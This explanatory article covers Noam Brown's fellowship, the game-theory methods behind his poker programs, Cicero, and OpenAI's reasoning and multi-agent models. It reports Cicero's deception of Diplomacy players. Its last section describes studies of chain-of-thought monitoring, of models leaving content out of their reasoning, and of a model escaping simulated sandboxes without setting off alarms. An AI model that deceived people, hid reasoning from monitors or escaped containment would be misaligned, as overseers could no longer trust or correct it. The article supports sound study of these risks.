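# Noam Brown's 2018 Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship and what followed

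## What was the fellowship, and what did Noam Brown receive?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship gave financial support to doctoral students in artificial intelligence (AI). Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran the fellowship and named a new class of fellows each year from 2018 to 2022. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was in the first class. He and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, had already built Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at no-limit poker. Brown later worked at Facebook (now Meta) and at OpenAI, where he helped create language models that work through a problem at length before answering.

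Open Philanthropy made the award in May 2018 to seven students chosen from more than 180 applicants. Its official grant record, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, lists Daniel Dewey as the grant investigator and files the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy explained there that it had this category because it believed AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had. It thought the most likely result was a large gain in human well-being, but it also saw significant risks.

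A funder with these worries was therefore paying a student who built game-playing programs. Whether that makes sense depends on the distinction between safety and capabilities research. Safety research mainly aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable or aligned with what people intend, while capabilities research mainly aims to make them able to do more. The two can overlap. For example, a method that lets a robot learn without damaging itself or its surroundings is a safety result that also makes the robot more useful.

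### What Open Philanthropy asked of its fellows

Open Philanthropy said it had selected the seven for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in putting AI's long-term, large-scale effects at the centre of their research. The first three criteria would suit most academic prizes. The fourth set the fellowship apart, and it concerned what applicants cared about, regardless of what they were working on at the time.

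How Brown met that criterion is unknown, because the grant record contains a short biography of each fellow but no reasons for the individual choices. According to his biography, Brown applied game theory to build systems capable of strategic reasoning in imperfect-information games, such as poker, where players cannot see everything that matters to their choice. This is capabilities research by the definition above. Some of the other fellows' interests were much closer to safety: Aditi Raghunathan wanted machine learning systems with provable reliability, Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots that learn with safety guarantees, and Ruth Fong studied what goes on inside neural networks. But Brown was not the only fellow with a background in capabilities research. Chris Maddison, who worked on general tools for inference and optimisation, had been a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's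 Go-playing program.

Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to think about which kinds of research would be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they judged "most likely to improve outcomes from progress in AI". A fellow could therefore keep working on game-playing algorithms if they concluded that better ones would improve those outcomes.

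Open Philanthropy wanted the programme to support a small group of promising researchers and to build a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". It planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet one another and other researchers with similar interests. The community mattered to the design because Open Philanthropy was not going to tell fellows what to study, so any influence it had on their choices would have to come through the people they met and the arguments they heard.

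On a later version of the programme's web page, Open Philanthropy did suggest topics. The page mentions the AI company Anthropic, founded in 2021, so Brown's class cannot have applied on the strength of this version. Its suggestions centre on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even once the systems are far more capable than the designers. They fall into three broad groups:

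- Reward learning, which means getting a system to learn a goal too complex for anyone to write down. The page gives the example of a system told simply to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do it.
- Reliability, which means good behaviour on inputs unlike those in training, including inputs that somebody has designed to manipulate the system.
- Interpretability, which means being able to inspect how a trained model reaches its decisions.

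Poker does not obviously fit any of these groups. But Open Philanthropy presented the list as examples, encouraged applications on other topics, and said its basic aim was to enable excellent researchers to "think through for themselves" which work was most valuable. According to UCSB GradPost, a news site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the 2020 call for applications was open to students interested in any research topic within AI.

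The published documents do not require fellows to do safety research, change their topic, produce a given number of papers, or stay out of AI companies during or after the doctorate. Individual award letters may have added conditions, but a ban on company work is unlikely, since Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind when Open Philanthropy selected him. Brown's move to Facebook later the same year would not have been unusual in this class.

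Open Philanthropy also funded safety researchers more directly that year. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away, lists about $159,000 in scholarships over two years for two AI researchers. According to the record, the scholarships were meant to bring more people into technical AI safety, and they went to students whom Open Philanthropy considered both qualified and "value-aligned". The description of the fellowship has no such language. The difference suggests that the fellowship was a bet that able people who took the long-term effects of AI seriously would do some good in whatever part of the field they ended up. The fellowship was funded from the budget for AI risk, so its motive was safety, but its terms did not restrict fellows to safety research.

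### Where the award fell in Brown's career

Brown came to research from finance. According to Brown's own website, he worked in algorithmic trading and then at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body, where he studied the effects of such trading on financial markets. The main dates from his doctorate to his thesis are these:

- 2014: Brown begins his doctorate in computer science. The year rests on weak sources, chiefly a set of notes on Brown's work by the blogger caihuaiguang. It agrees with Weekday's *Noam Brown*, a profile on a recruitment site, which gives 2014 as the year of an earlier master's degree in robotics, also from Carnegie Mellon. He was certainly in the department soon afterwards, since it is his address on a paper about poker, Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, from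 2015.
- January 2017: Libratus beats four professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, as Spice (2018), in *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal*, recounted for the university.
- May 2018: Open Philanthropy names Brown a fellow.
- 2018, month unknown: Brown joins Facebook's AI laboratory while still a student. Maderer and Young (2019), in *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker*, reported in July 2019 that he had joined "last year" and was finishing his doctorate as a research scientist there.
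- November 2018: Carnegie Mellon announces a medal for Libratus, and Spice mentions that Brown holds a fellowship from Tencent AI Lab, the research arm of the Chinese internet company, as well as the one from Open Philanthropy.
- June 2019: Facebook celebrates Brown's place on a list of young innovators in Meta Research's *Q&A with 2019 Innovator Under 35 Noam Brown* (2019), and describes him as one of its research scientists.
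- July 2019: Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announce Pluribus, a program that beats professionals at six-player poker.
- 2020: Brown completes the doctorate with a thesis entitled *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*.

Libratus won about sixteen months before the award, so the fellowship played no part in the win, which is better seen as one of the reasons for the award. Open Philanthropy mentioned it in Brown's biography, along with a 2017 best-paper prize from NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a research prize named after the AI pioneer Allen Newell. When he received the fellowship, Brown had an established line of work and perhaps two years of study left, and for much of that time he would also be working for one of the world's largest technology companies.

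### How much money there was

Open Philanthropy published a total for the class but no figure for individual fellows, and the total has since changed. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives about $1,135,000 over five years, and the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, an announcement from the time, rounds this to about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy's grant record now gives about $1,245,000. The organisation calls this an estimate because it could not be sure of future tuition costs or exchange rates, and three of the seven fellows were at European universities. Divided equally, the higher total comes to about $178,000 per fellow and the lower one to about $162,000.

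An equal division probably gives a poor estimate of what Brown received. The earliest detailed terms are from the round that closed in October 2019, which Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* summarised for Rutgers students. Each year, a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees, up to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. The sums were the same in 2020 and in autumn 2021, when Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised the programme to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The 2021 terms also included possible renewal beyond five years.

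It cannot be established whether the 2018 class had these terms. If it did, and if Brown began his doctorate in 2014, the fellowship would have covered only his fifth year, the 2018–19 academic year, paying $50,000 plus Carnegie Mellon's tuition and fees. Michael Janner, who had not yet started his doctorate when Open Philanthropy chose him, would have received five years of support, worth $250,000 before tuition. The class total spans five years, which fits these terms, because only a student just starting a doctorate could use all five. On these assumptions, Brown's share was well below the average, and the fellowship did not cover his last year before graduating in 2020 unless Open Philanthropy extended it.

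Brown's other income could have reduced what he needed or took from Open Philanthropy. He had the Tencent fellowship by November 2018 and the Facebook job from some point that year. The announcements don't give the value of the Tencent award or make clear whether Brown still drew a stipend after Facebook hired him. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have minded such overlaps. In 2021 Bergal invited applications from students who already had funding but found the programme's "mission and community" appealing, and for a student in Brown's position the introductions may have been more useful than the money.

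### What the fellowship paid for

The acknowledgments in Brown's papers only partly show how much the fellowship contributed to his work.

The clearest acknowledgement of the fellowship is in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), which introduced faster versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play algorithm behind Brown's poker programs. Brown and Sandholm credited three grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and one from the Army Research Office with supporting the work, and added that Brown "is also sponsored by" the Open Philanthropy and Tencent fellowships. This wording links the grants to the research and the fellowships to Brown himself, which is normal because a doctoral fellowship supports a student regardless of the project. As a result, Open Philanthropy's money can't be traced to a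 particular result.

Brown's other papers from the period add little. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) acknowledges the same government funders and a supercomputing centre, but neither fellowship. The omission is unsurprising because the paper came out in the month of the award, when the work must have been largely complete. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) lists Brown at both Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Research and has no funding acknowledgement before its references. A biography for Brown's talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *AI for Imperfect-Information Game Settings*, says more broadly that the two fellowships supported "his PhD", without separating their contributions or listing expenses.

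The slides for Brown's thesis talk, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, present five main pieces of research. Two of them, a way of skipping unpromising moves during training and the depth-limited search method, date from papers of 2017 and May 2018, before the award. The other three are the faster versions of CFR, a version that uses neural networks, and ReBeL, a system that combines learning with search. Brown published these after he became a fellow, so the fellowship is more likely to have helped support them, though by then he also had Facebook's backing.

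Pluribus, the best-known result of those years, is the hardest to link to the fellowship. Maderer and Young wrote that the NSF and the Army Research Office supported Carnegie Mellon's side of the research, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center provided computing time, and Facebook paid the professionals' fees. They did not mention Open Philanthropy. The fellowship may well have covered part of Brown's living costs while he worked on the program, but the only evidence for a connection is that the dates overlap.

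## What did Brown build at Carnegie Mellon and Meta?

Brown later helped build Cicero, which plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Like Libratus and Pluribus, Cicero trains beforehand and also plans during the game. Chess programs had planned during games for decades, but their methods do not work when players hide information from one another.

### Why hidden cards defeat the methods used for chess

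A chess program searches several moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards to the best move. It can ignore the rest of the game, but a poker program cannot, because the value of a poker position depends on what the players might have done elsewhere in the game.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that only player 1 can see. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If player 1 keeps it, player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would sell the coin when it landed heads, keep it when it landed tails, and make 75 cents on average. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and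 tails the rest, which holds player 1 to an average of zero.

Swapping the two sale prices leaves the rules for guessing unchanged, but player 2 should now guess heads three quarters of the time. Player 2 therefore cannot work out how to guess by studying the guessing alone. Similarly, whether a poker player should call a large bet depends on which other hands the opponent would have bet.

Poker programs therefore need a strategy for the whole game, including how often to bluff. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the rules of a two-player game favour neither side, and one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

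### How counterfactual regret minimization works

CFR, which other researchers published in 2007, approaches an equilibrium through repeated self-play. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy the program used.

In a round of rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win gains a point and a defeat loses one. If the program plays rock against paper, it loses a point. Rock gets a regret of 0 because the program played it. Paper would have tied, which is one point better, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, which is two points better, so its regret is 2. The program next plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, so it plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

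If the opponent then plays rock, the new mixture loses a third of a point on average. Rock would have done 1/3 better, paper 4/3 better and scissors 2/3 worse, so the running totals become 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next probabilities are 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3. The strategy can keep swinging like this, but when both players use the method, their average strategies over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time.

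A poker hand involves many decisions. After simulating a hand, the program calculates what the alternatives to each decision would have earned. It can do this because it is playing a copy of itself and can calculate how the copy would have responded. If its action won $50 and another would have won $100, the other action's regret rises by 50. "Counterfactual" in the name refers to these hypothetical results.

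CFR's average regret provably shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. This guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. In practice the best versions of CFR converge much faster, and much of Brown's doctoral work went into speeding them up further.

In September 2018, four months after the fellowship award, Brown and Sandholm released Discounted CFR, a version of CFR that reduced the influence of early mistakes. In their example, a player chooses between three actions worth 0, 1 and minus 1,000,000. CFR starts by trying all three equally, and the third action drags the average result down to about minus 333,333. The first two actions beat that average by 333,333 and 333,334, and the gap between these regrets then grows by only one point per round. CFR+, the leading version at the time, needs 471,407 rounds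 to settle entirely on the best action.

The simplest remedy, Linear CFR, weights each round by its number, so the tenth round counts ten times as much as the first. It settles on the best action in 970 rounds. The version that Brown and Sandholm recommended for general use shrinks positive and negative regrets at different rates. It usually did two or three times better than CFR+ on poker positions, but no better on a small card game without disastrous moves. Pluribus later used Linear CFR in its early training, so the paper that acknowledges the fellowship contributed indirectly to that program.

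### Libratus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a computer to go through even once. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm described how Libratus dealt with this by computing a strategy in advance, calculating further during play, and repairing the strategy overnight.

The precomputed strategy, or "blueprint", came from running CFR on a simplified game. The simplified game treated a bet of $101 like a bet of $100, and grouped the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million classes. It kept all the detail of the cards in the first two of the four betting rounds, where Libratus normally followed the blueprint directly. In the last two rounds, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth.

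From the third round on, Libratus solved the rest of the game again, this time treating every possible hand separately. It did so again whenever the opponent made a bet that its current plan didn't cover. As the coin example shows, solving part of a game on its own is risky. Libratus mostly avoided the problem by adding an imaginary option to the calculation. With each possible hand, the opponent could stop playing and take the value that the blueprint assigned to that hand. A new strategy that gave the opponent more than this would have been worse than the blueprint, so the calculation favoured strategies that did not.

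This safeguard made a large difference in some cases. In one scaled-down poker game, the blueprint could lose at most about 41 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand to a perfect opponent. Re-solving without the safeguard raised that to 397 thousandths, while re-solving with it lowered it to about 10. But re-solving without the safeguard did better in another test game, and Libratus used that method once per hand, when it first reached the third round.

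The overnight repairs dealt with bets that the blueprint had to round off. Each night, Libratus picked three opening-round bet sizes that the professionals used often but that were far from any size in the blueprint, and calculated proper responses to them. One of the professionals, Jimmy Chou, told Carnegie Mellon University during the match that whenever they found a weakness, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day". Libratus used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps to fill, not to model and exploit their habits, and the new responses would work against anybody.

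In the January 2017 match, Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four professionals individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports total winnings of $1,766,250 in chips. The chips were not real money, but the professionals had a reason to try because they split a $200,000 prize based on their performance. Brown and Sandholm reported a statistical significance of 99.98%. That figure assumes the hands were independent, which is not quite right because both sides adapted, but the margin was large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

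Published figures for the computing cost vary by a factor of eight, mostly because they count different things. They are in core hours, meaning one processor core running for one hour:

- About 25 million covers everything. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, attributed 13 million to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the blueprint, 3 million to re-solving and 3 million to the repairs.
- About 15 million is Sandholm's figure for building the program, which TOP500's *bridges supercomputer used to build ai model for beating humans at poker* reported around the start of the match. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* gives the same number for two months of developing strategies.
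- About 3 million, or roughly $100,000, is the training cost on Brown's thesis slides. This may be the blueprint's 6 million counted another way, since the program used only 14 of the 28 cores in each machine it occupied.

### Pluribus

Adding players removes the guarantee that made equilibrium strategies attractive. An equilibrium still exists with six players, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in a large game, and playing one might not help. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrated the second problem with a game in which players each choose a spot on a ring and try to stay far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player follows a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, and some will do badly. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up the guarantee and aimed for a program that consistently beat strong humans in practice.

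The second obstacle was that searching to the end of each hand, as Libratus always did, would have required too much calculation with six players. Pluribus used depth-limited search, which stops after a few moves and estimates the value of what follows.

The obvious way of making that estimate fails in a game with hidden information. If a player searches one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors and assumes that the opponent will reply with the equilibrium mixture, all three moves appear to be worth zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as anything else, but a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

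Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos had published a solution for two-player games in May 2018. When the search stops, the opponent can choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game. A lopsided strategy then looks bad because the opponent can choose a way of playing that punishes it. Brown and his colleagues used this method to build a program that beat two earlier leading poker programs while running on a four-core processor. Playing at that level had previously required a supercomputer.

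Pluribus extended the idea to six players and gave each of them a choice of four strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it that were biased towards folding, calling or raising. It also computed its play for every hand it could be holding before acting on its actual cards, which kept its bets from revealing them.

In the main test, in June 2019, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Over 10,000 hands and 12 days, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or nearly $5 with a $100 big blind. The standard error was 25 thousandths, even after a statistical correction removed much of the luck. A program with no advantage would do this well about 3% of the time, so the evidence of an advantage is good but much weaker than for Libratus.

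A second test put one professional at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson lost 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand between them. Facebook AI (2019) later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10. Pluribus was better than the professionals as a group, but Loeliger's loss was too small relative to the standard error to establish that it was better than the best of them.

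Computing Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and the program ran on 28 processor cores during play. After the match, Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, "we're going to close the books on poker now". He held an ownership interest in two companies founded by Sandholm, both of which had exclusive licences to the Carnegie Mellon code that made up most of Pluribus. One of them, Strategy Robot, was applying the laboratory's technology to defence and intelligence, according to Maderer and Young, although the poker-specific code written with Facebook could not be used for defence work.

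### What Brown learned about search

Brown concluded from poker that computation during play can replace a great deal of training. Researchers now use the term "test-time compute" for computation a system does while deciding rather than during training.

The clearest evidence that search mattered comes from a test of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's previous program. Playing only from its blueprint, which took millions of core hours to train, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so it was no better than its predecessor. When it added search, using the full re-solving method, it won by 63, with a margin of 28. In his thesis talk, Brown made the same point about Go with a chart in which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it used search.

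In a later TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This must be an extrapolation, since nobody could have trained the larger program.

Pluribus is less clear evidence, although the drop from millions of core hours to 12,400 is striking. Facebook AI credited the drop to faster self-play algorithms as well as the new search. Search also relied on training, because both poker programs used their blueprints to estimate how the rest of a hand would go.

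Brown's last major poker system, ReBeL, brought search into training. It treated the probabilities of the hands each player might hold as part of the position. A position defined this way has a definite value, as in chess, so a neural network can learn to estimate it through self-play. But ReBeL's guarantees still applied only to two-player games where one side wins what the other loses. Brown ended the thesis talk by noting that AI systems were still bad at cooperation, negotiation and forming coalitions.

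### Cicero

Brown was part of the Meta team that announced Cicero, a program that plays the game Diplomacy in written English, in November 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises.

Self-play alone was a poor fit for this task. Brown explained in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast, that self-play in two-player games like chess leads towards a strategy that cannot lose on average, but that this strategy stops being useful outside such games. In Diplomacy, a program trained only against itself may also develop customs that human allies do not share.

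Cicero therefore started from a model of how people play, trained on records of human games. On each turn it predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then looked for better ones. Its planning method scored a strategy by its expected result minus a penalty for departing from the human prediction. A heavier penalty keeps play closer to human habits.

Cicero then gave the language model the moves its plan set out for itself and for the player it was addressing, and the model wrote a message consistent with them. The model had learned to do this from messages in human games, which the team had labelled with the moves the players probably had in mind. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have damaged Cicero's position.

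According to the team's paper in *Science*, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the human average of 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Brown told Latent Space that many people in AI safety were "really happy" with this design. Cicero acted on specific moves that its developers could inspect, so, in Brown's words, "it's not just a language model running loose". He recalled that a number of researchers had got in touch to say the approach might be a good way to make such systems safe. This is Brown's own recollection, and he did not name the researchers. The reasoning is sound, though limited, because a developer can check a list of planned moves much more easily than the inner workings of a language model.

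Researchers dispute how far the plan controlled what Cicero told people. Meta's team described the program as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, because it based its messages on moves it planned to make at the time. It could still change its plan later. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception*, a 2024 review. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then offered to protect England there, and told Germany that England trusted it. In another, Cicero explained a technical outage by telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

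The first example is more serious because it looks like deception over several messages rather than a change of plan. The second shows a limit of the design, because the intended moves covered what armies and fleets would do and placed little restriction on anything else Cicero wrote. In response to press coverage of the review, Meta said that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use Cicero in products. Its response addressed the risk to the public but not whether Cicero had deceived its opponents.

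## What has Brown done at OpenAI, and how does it bear on safety?

Brown moved from Meta to OpenAI in mid-2023, about three years after finishing his doctorate. By September 2024, OpenAI was crediting him for work on o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. This approach was close to what Brown had learned about search from poker.

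### Brown's part in o1

*OpenAI o1 Contributions* lists Brown as one of 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research behind the model. It lists seven other people under leadership, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge, and a longer group of core contributors. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, and OpenAI does not explain who did what. OpenAI therefore considered Brown one of the couple of dozen people most important to the research, but the credits do not support calling him its inventor or leader.

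Brown also shares credit with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He told the Latent Space podcast that they had both believed training ever larger models would become too expensive before it produced superintelligence, and that AI needed some further method of reasoning. Brown expected finding one to take a long time, while Sutskever thought it might not be so hard. Brown now says Sutskever was right. The podcast's hosts added that Sutskever had explored the idea in 2021 in a project called GPT-Zero, though they described this as unconfirmed.

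According to Brown, many OpenAI researchers had seen similar training mainly as a way to get more out of limited data, and had thought little about letting models reason for longer. He also recalled a colleague who left for a competitor before the launch because he thought OpenAI was overestimating the new models. After the launch, the competitor reorganised its research around reasoning models. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the value of these models was less obvious beforehand than it looks now.

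### Why models improve when they reason for longer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, all the work must fit into that computation. Writing out steps removes this limit, because the model can use each intermediate result when it produces later tokens. To multiply 47 by 36, for instance, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

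Earlier models could also write out their steps if a user asked. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 to do this well through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples to copy. OpenAI has not published its exact algorithm, but in the basic form of the method, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Attempts that end in the right answer are rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to write in the ways that led to those answers. Over many problems, this strengthens useful habits such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

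Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to succeed. If a model finds the right approach to a problem one time in five, and can tell when it has, it succeeds 20% of the time with one try but 89% of the time with ten, since the chance of ten failures is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A model that cannot tell a good approach from a bad one gains much less. Brown told Latent Space that models need a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps them, and that the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

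OpenAI reported that each doubling of the computation o1 used while answering raised its accuracy by roughly the same amount. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its service for developers and marked o1 for retirement, so those scores are now of historical interest. In 2025 Brown, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu were the team behind an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how they used general-purpose reinforcement learning and no formal proof-checking tools. On the sixth problem,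 the model responded that it could not find a solution. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Brown discussed this progress that month in Dwarkesh Patel's *Noam Brown – Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement* (2026), a podcast interview. Xu Chao, who covered it for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported Brown's rule of thumb that each year models can solve mathematics problems that would take a human mathematician about ten times longer. The problems progress from school problems that take five seconds, to competition problems that take one minute and then ten, to Olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. By this rule, Brown had expected models to solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2028, so even an optimist about the method with inside knowledge underestimated it.

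On the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown argued that a single benchmark score can mislead because it leaves out how long the model was allowed to think. Safety tests have the same problem. If testers give a model an hour and a customer later gives it a week, the customer may find dangerous abilities that the testers missed. But a company can also use very long runs today to learn what cheaper models will be able to do in a few years.

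### Many agents working at once

By June 2025 Brown was on OpenAI's multi-agent team. An agent is a model that writes replies and also takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web or running code. Brown told Latent Space that the name was somewhat misleading, because the team was also trying to get models to reason for hours or days.

The two projects are connected. When a model reasons for three weeks, its user must wait that long for an answer, and its developers for the result of each experiment. Brown told Patel that companies solve this problem by hiring teams, and that AI developers can similarly run several agents in parallel. This is faster than using one agent for longer, but less efficient, because no single agent has all the relevant information.

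Brown also had a more speculative motive. He told Latent Space that today's AI systems are the cavemen of AI. Prehistoric people had the same anatomy as modern people but could not build semiconductors or nuclear reactors, and Brown attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He thinks large populations of AI agents might make similar gains. The analogy is suggestive, but the evidence so far comes from much smaller groups over much shorter periods.

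GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's first model with a true multi-agent system, and its multi-agent mode used four agents by default. According to Xu, Brown said that four agents finished some benchmarks in half the time one agent needed. That means twice as much total work, so the user pays double. Sixteen agents were faster still but somewhat less efficient. The gains also depend on how well the task divides. Web research divides easily and mathematics fairly well, but Brown doubted that 10,000 agents would help much in writing a novel.

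The Millennium Prize result used roughly 10,000 agents, which worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 per second. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Patel calculated that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to get through 130 billion tokens. But Brown told him that the multi-agent method deserved less than 10% of the credit, and that OpenAI had succeeded mainly because its underlying model was so strong. This is Brown's judgement, since OpenAI had not given the problem to a single agent, and careful comparisons at this scale would be extremely expensive. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he had little reason to play them down, although his remark also makes OpenAI's model look good.

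Even if Brown is right about the credit, the agents made the work much faster. One agent writing at the same rate would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens. It might have needed fewer tokens, since agents working in parallel duplicate some work, but it would not have found the answer in four days. OpenAI has since turned the research into a product. Lin Qibei (2026) reported in InfoQ's Chinese edition that the company began offering teams of agents to customers on 29 September.

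### Did readable reasoning make AI easier to oversee?

Reasoning models appealed to safety researchers mainly because people could read the reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that this gave developers a unique opportunity to look for signs that a model intended to misbehave. A model needs its written steps as a kind of working memory for hard tasks, so a complicated harmful plan is likely to show up in the text. They warned that this method would miss some misbehaviour and could stop working if developers changed how they built models.

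OpenAI also argued that reasoning helps models follow safety rules. In the abstract of the o1 system card, a document on the model's risks and testing, it wrote that o1 could reason about OpenAI's safety policies in context. A model that reasons before answering can work out what the user is asking for and which rule applies, so it may be harder to fool with a harmful request disguised as an innocent one.

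OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, citing both safety and competition. It also chose not to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide harmful reasoning.

Longer reasoning brought these benefits, but it also made models far more capable, which makes any failure to control them more harmful. The benefits have also become less secure. Reading a chain of thought works only if the model cannot do the important thinking without writing it down and cannot choose what the text reveals. OpenAI still had encouraging evidence on the second condition in March 2026, when *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning when told to.

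In early September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that made oversight possible were weakening. The technical report behind this conclusion, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

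Ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, gave the main figures:

- Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do it in ordinary use.
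- AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure covers only the test runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, so the test does not show how much its written reasoning would have helped. The mathematics result is stronger evidence that chains of thought are becoming less informative, because it directly measures how much a model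 can do without one.

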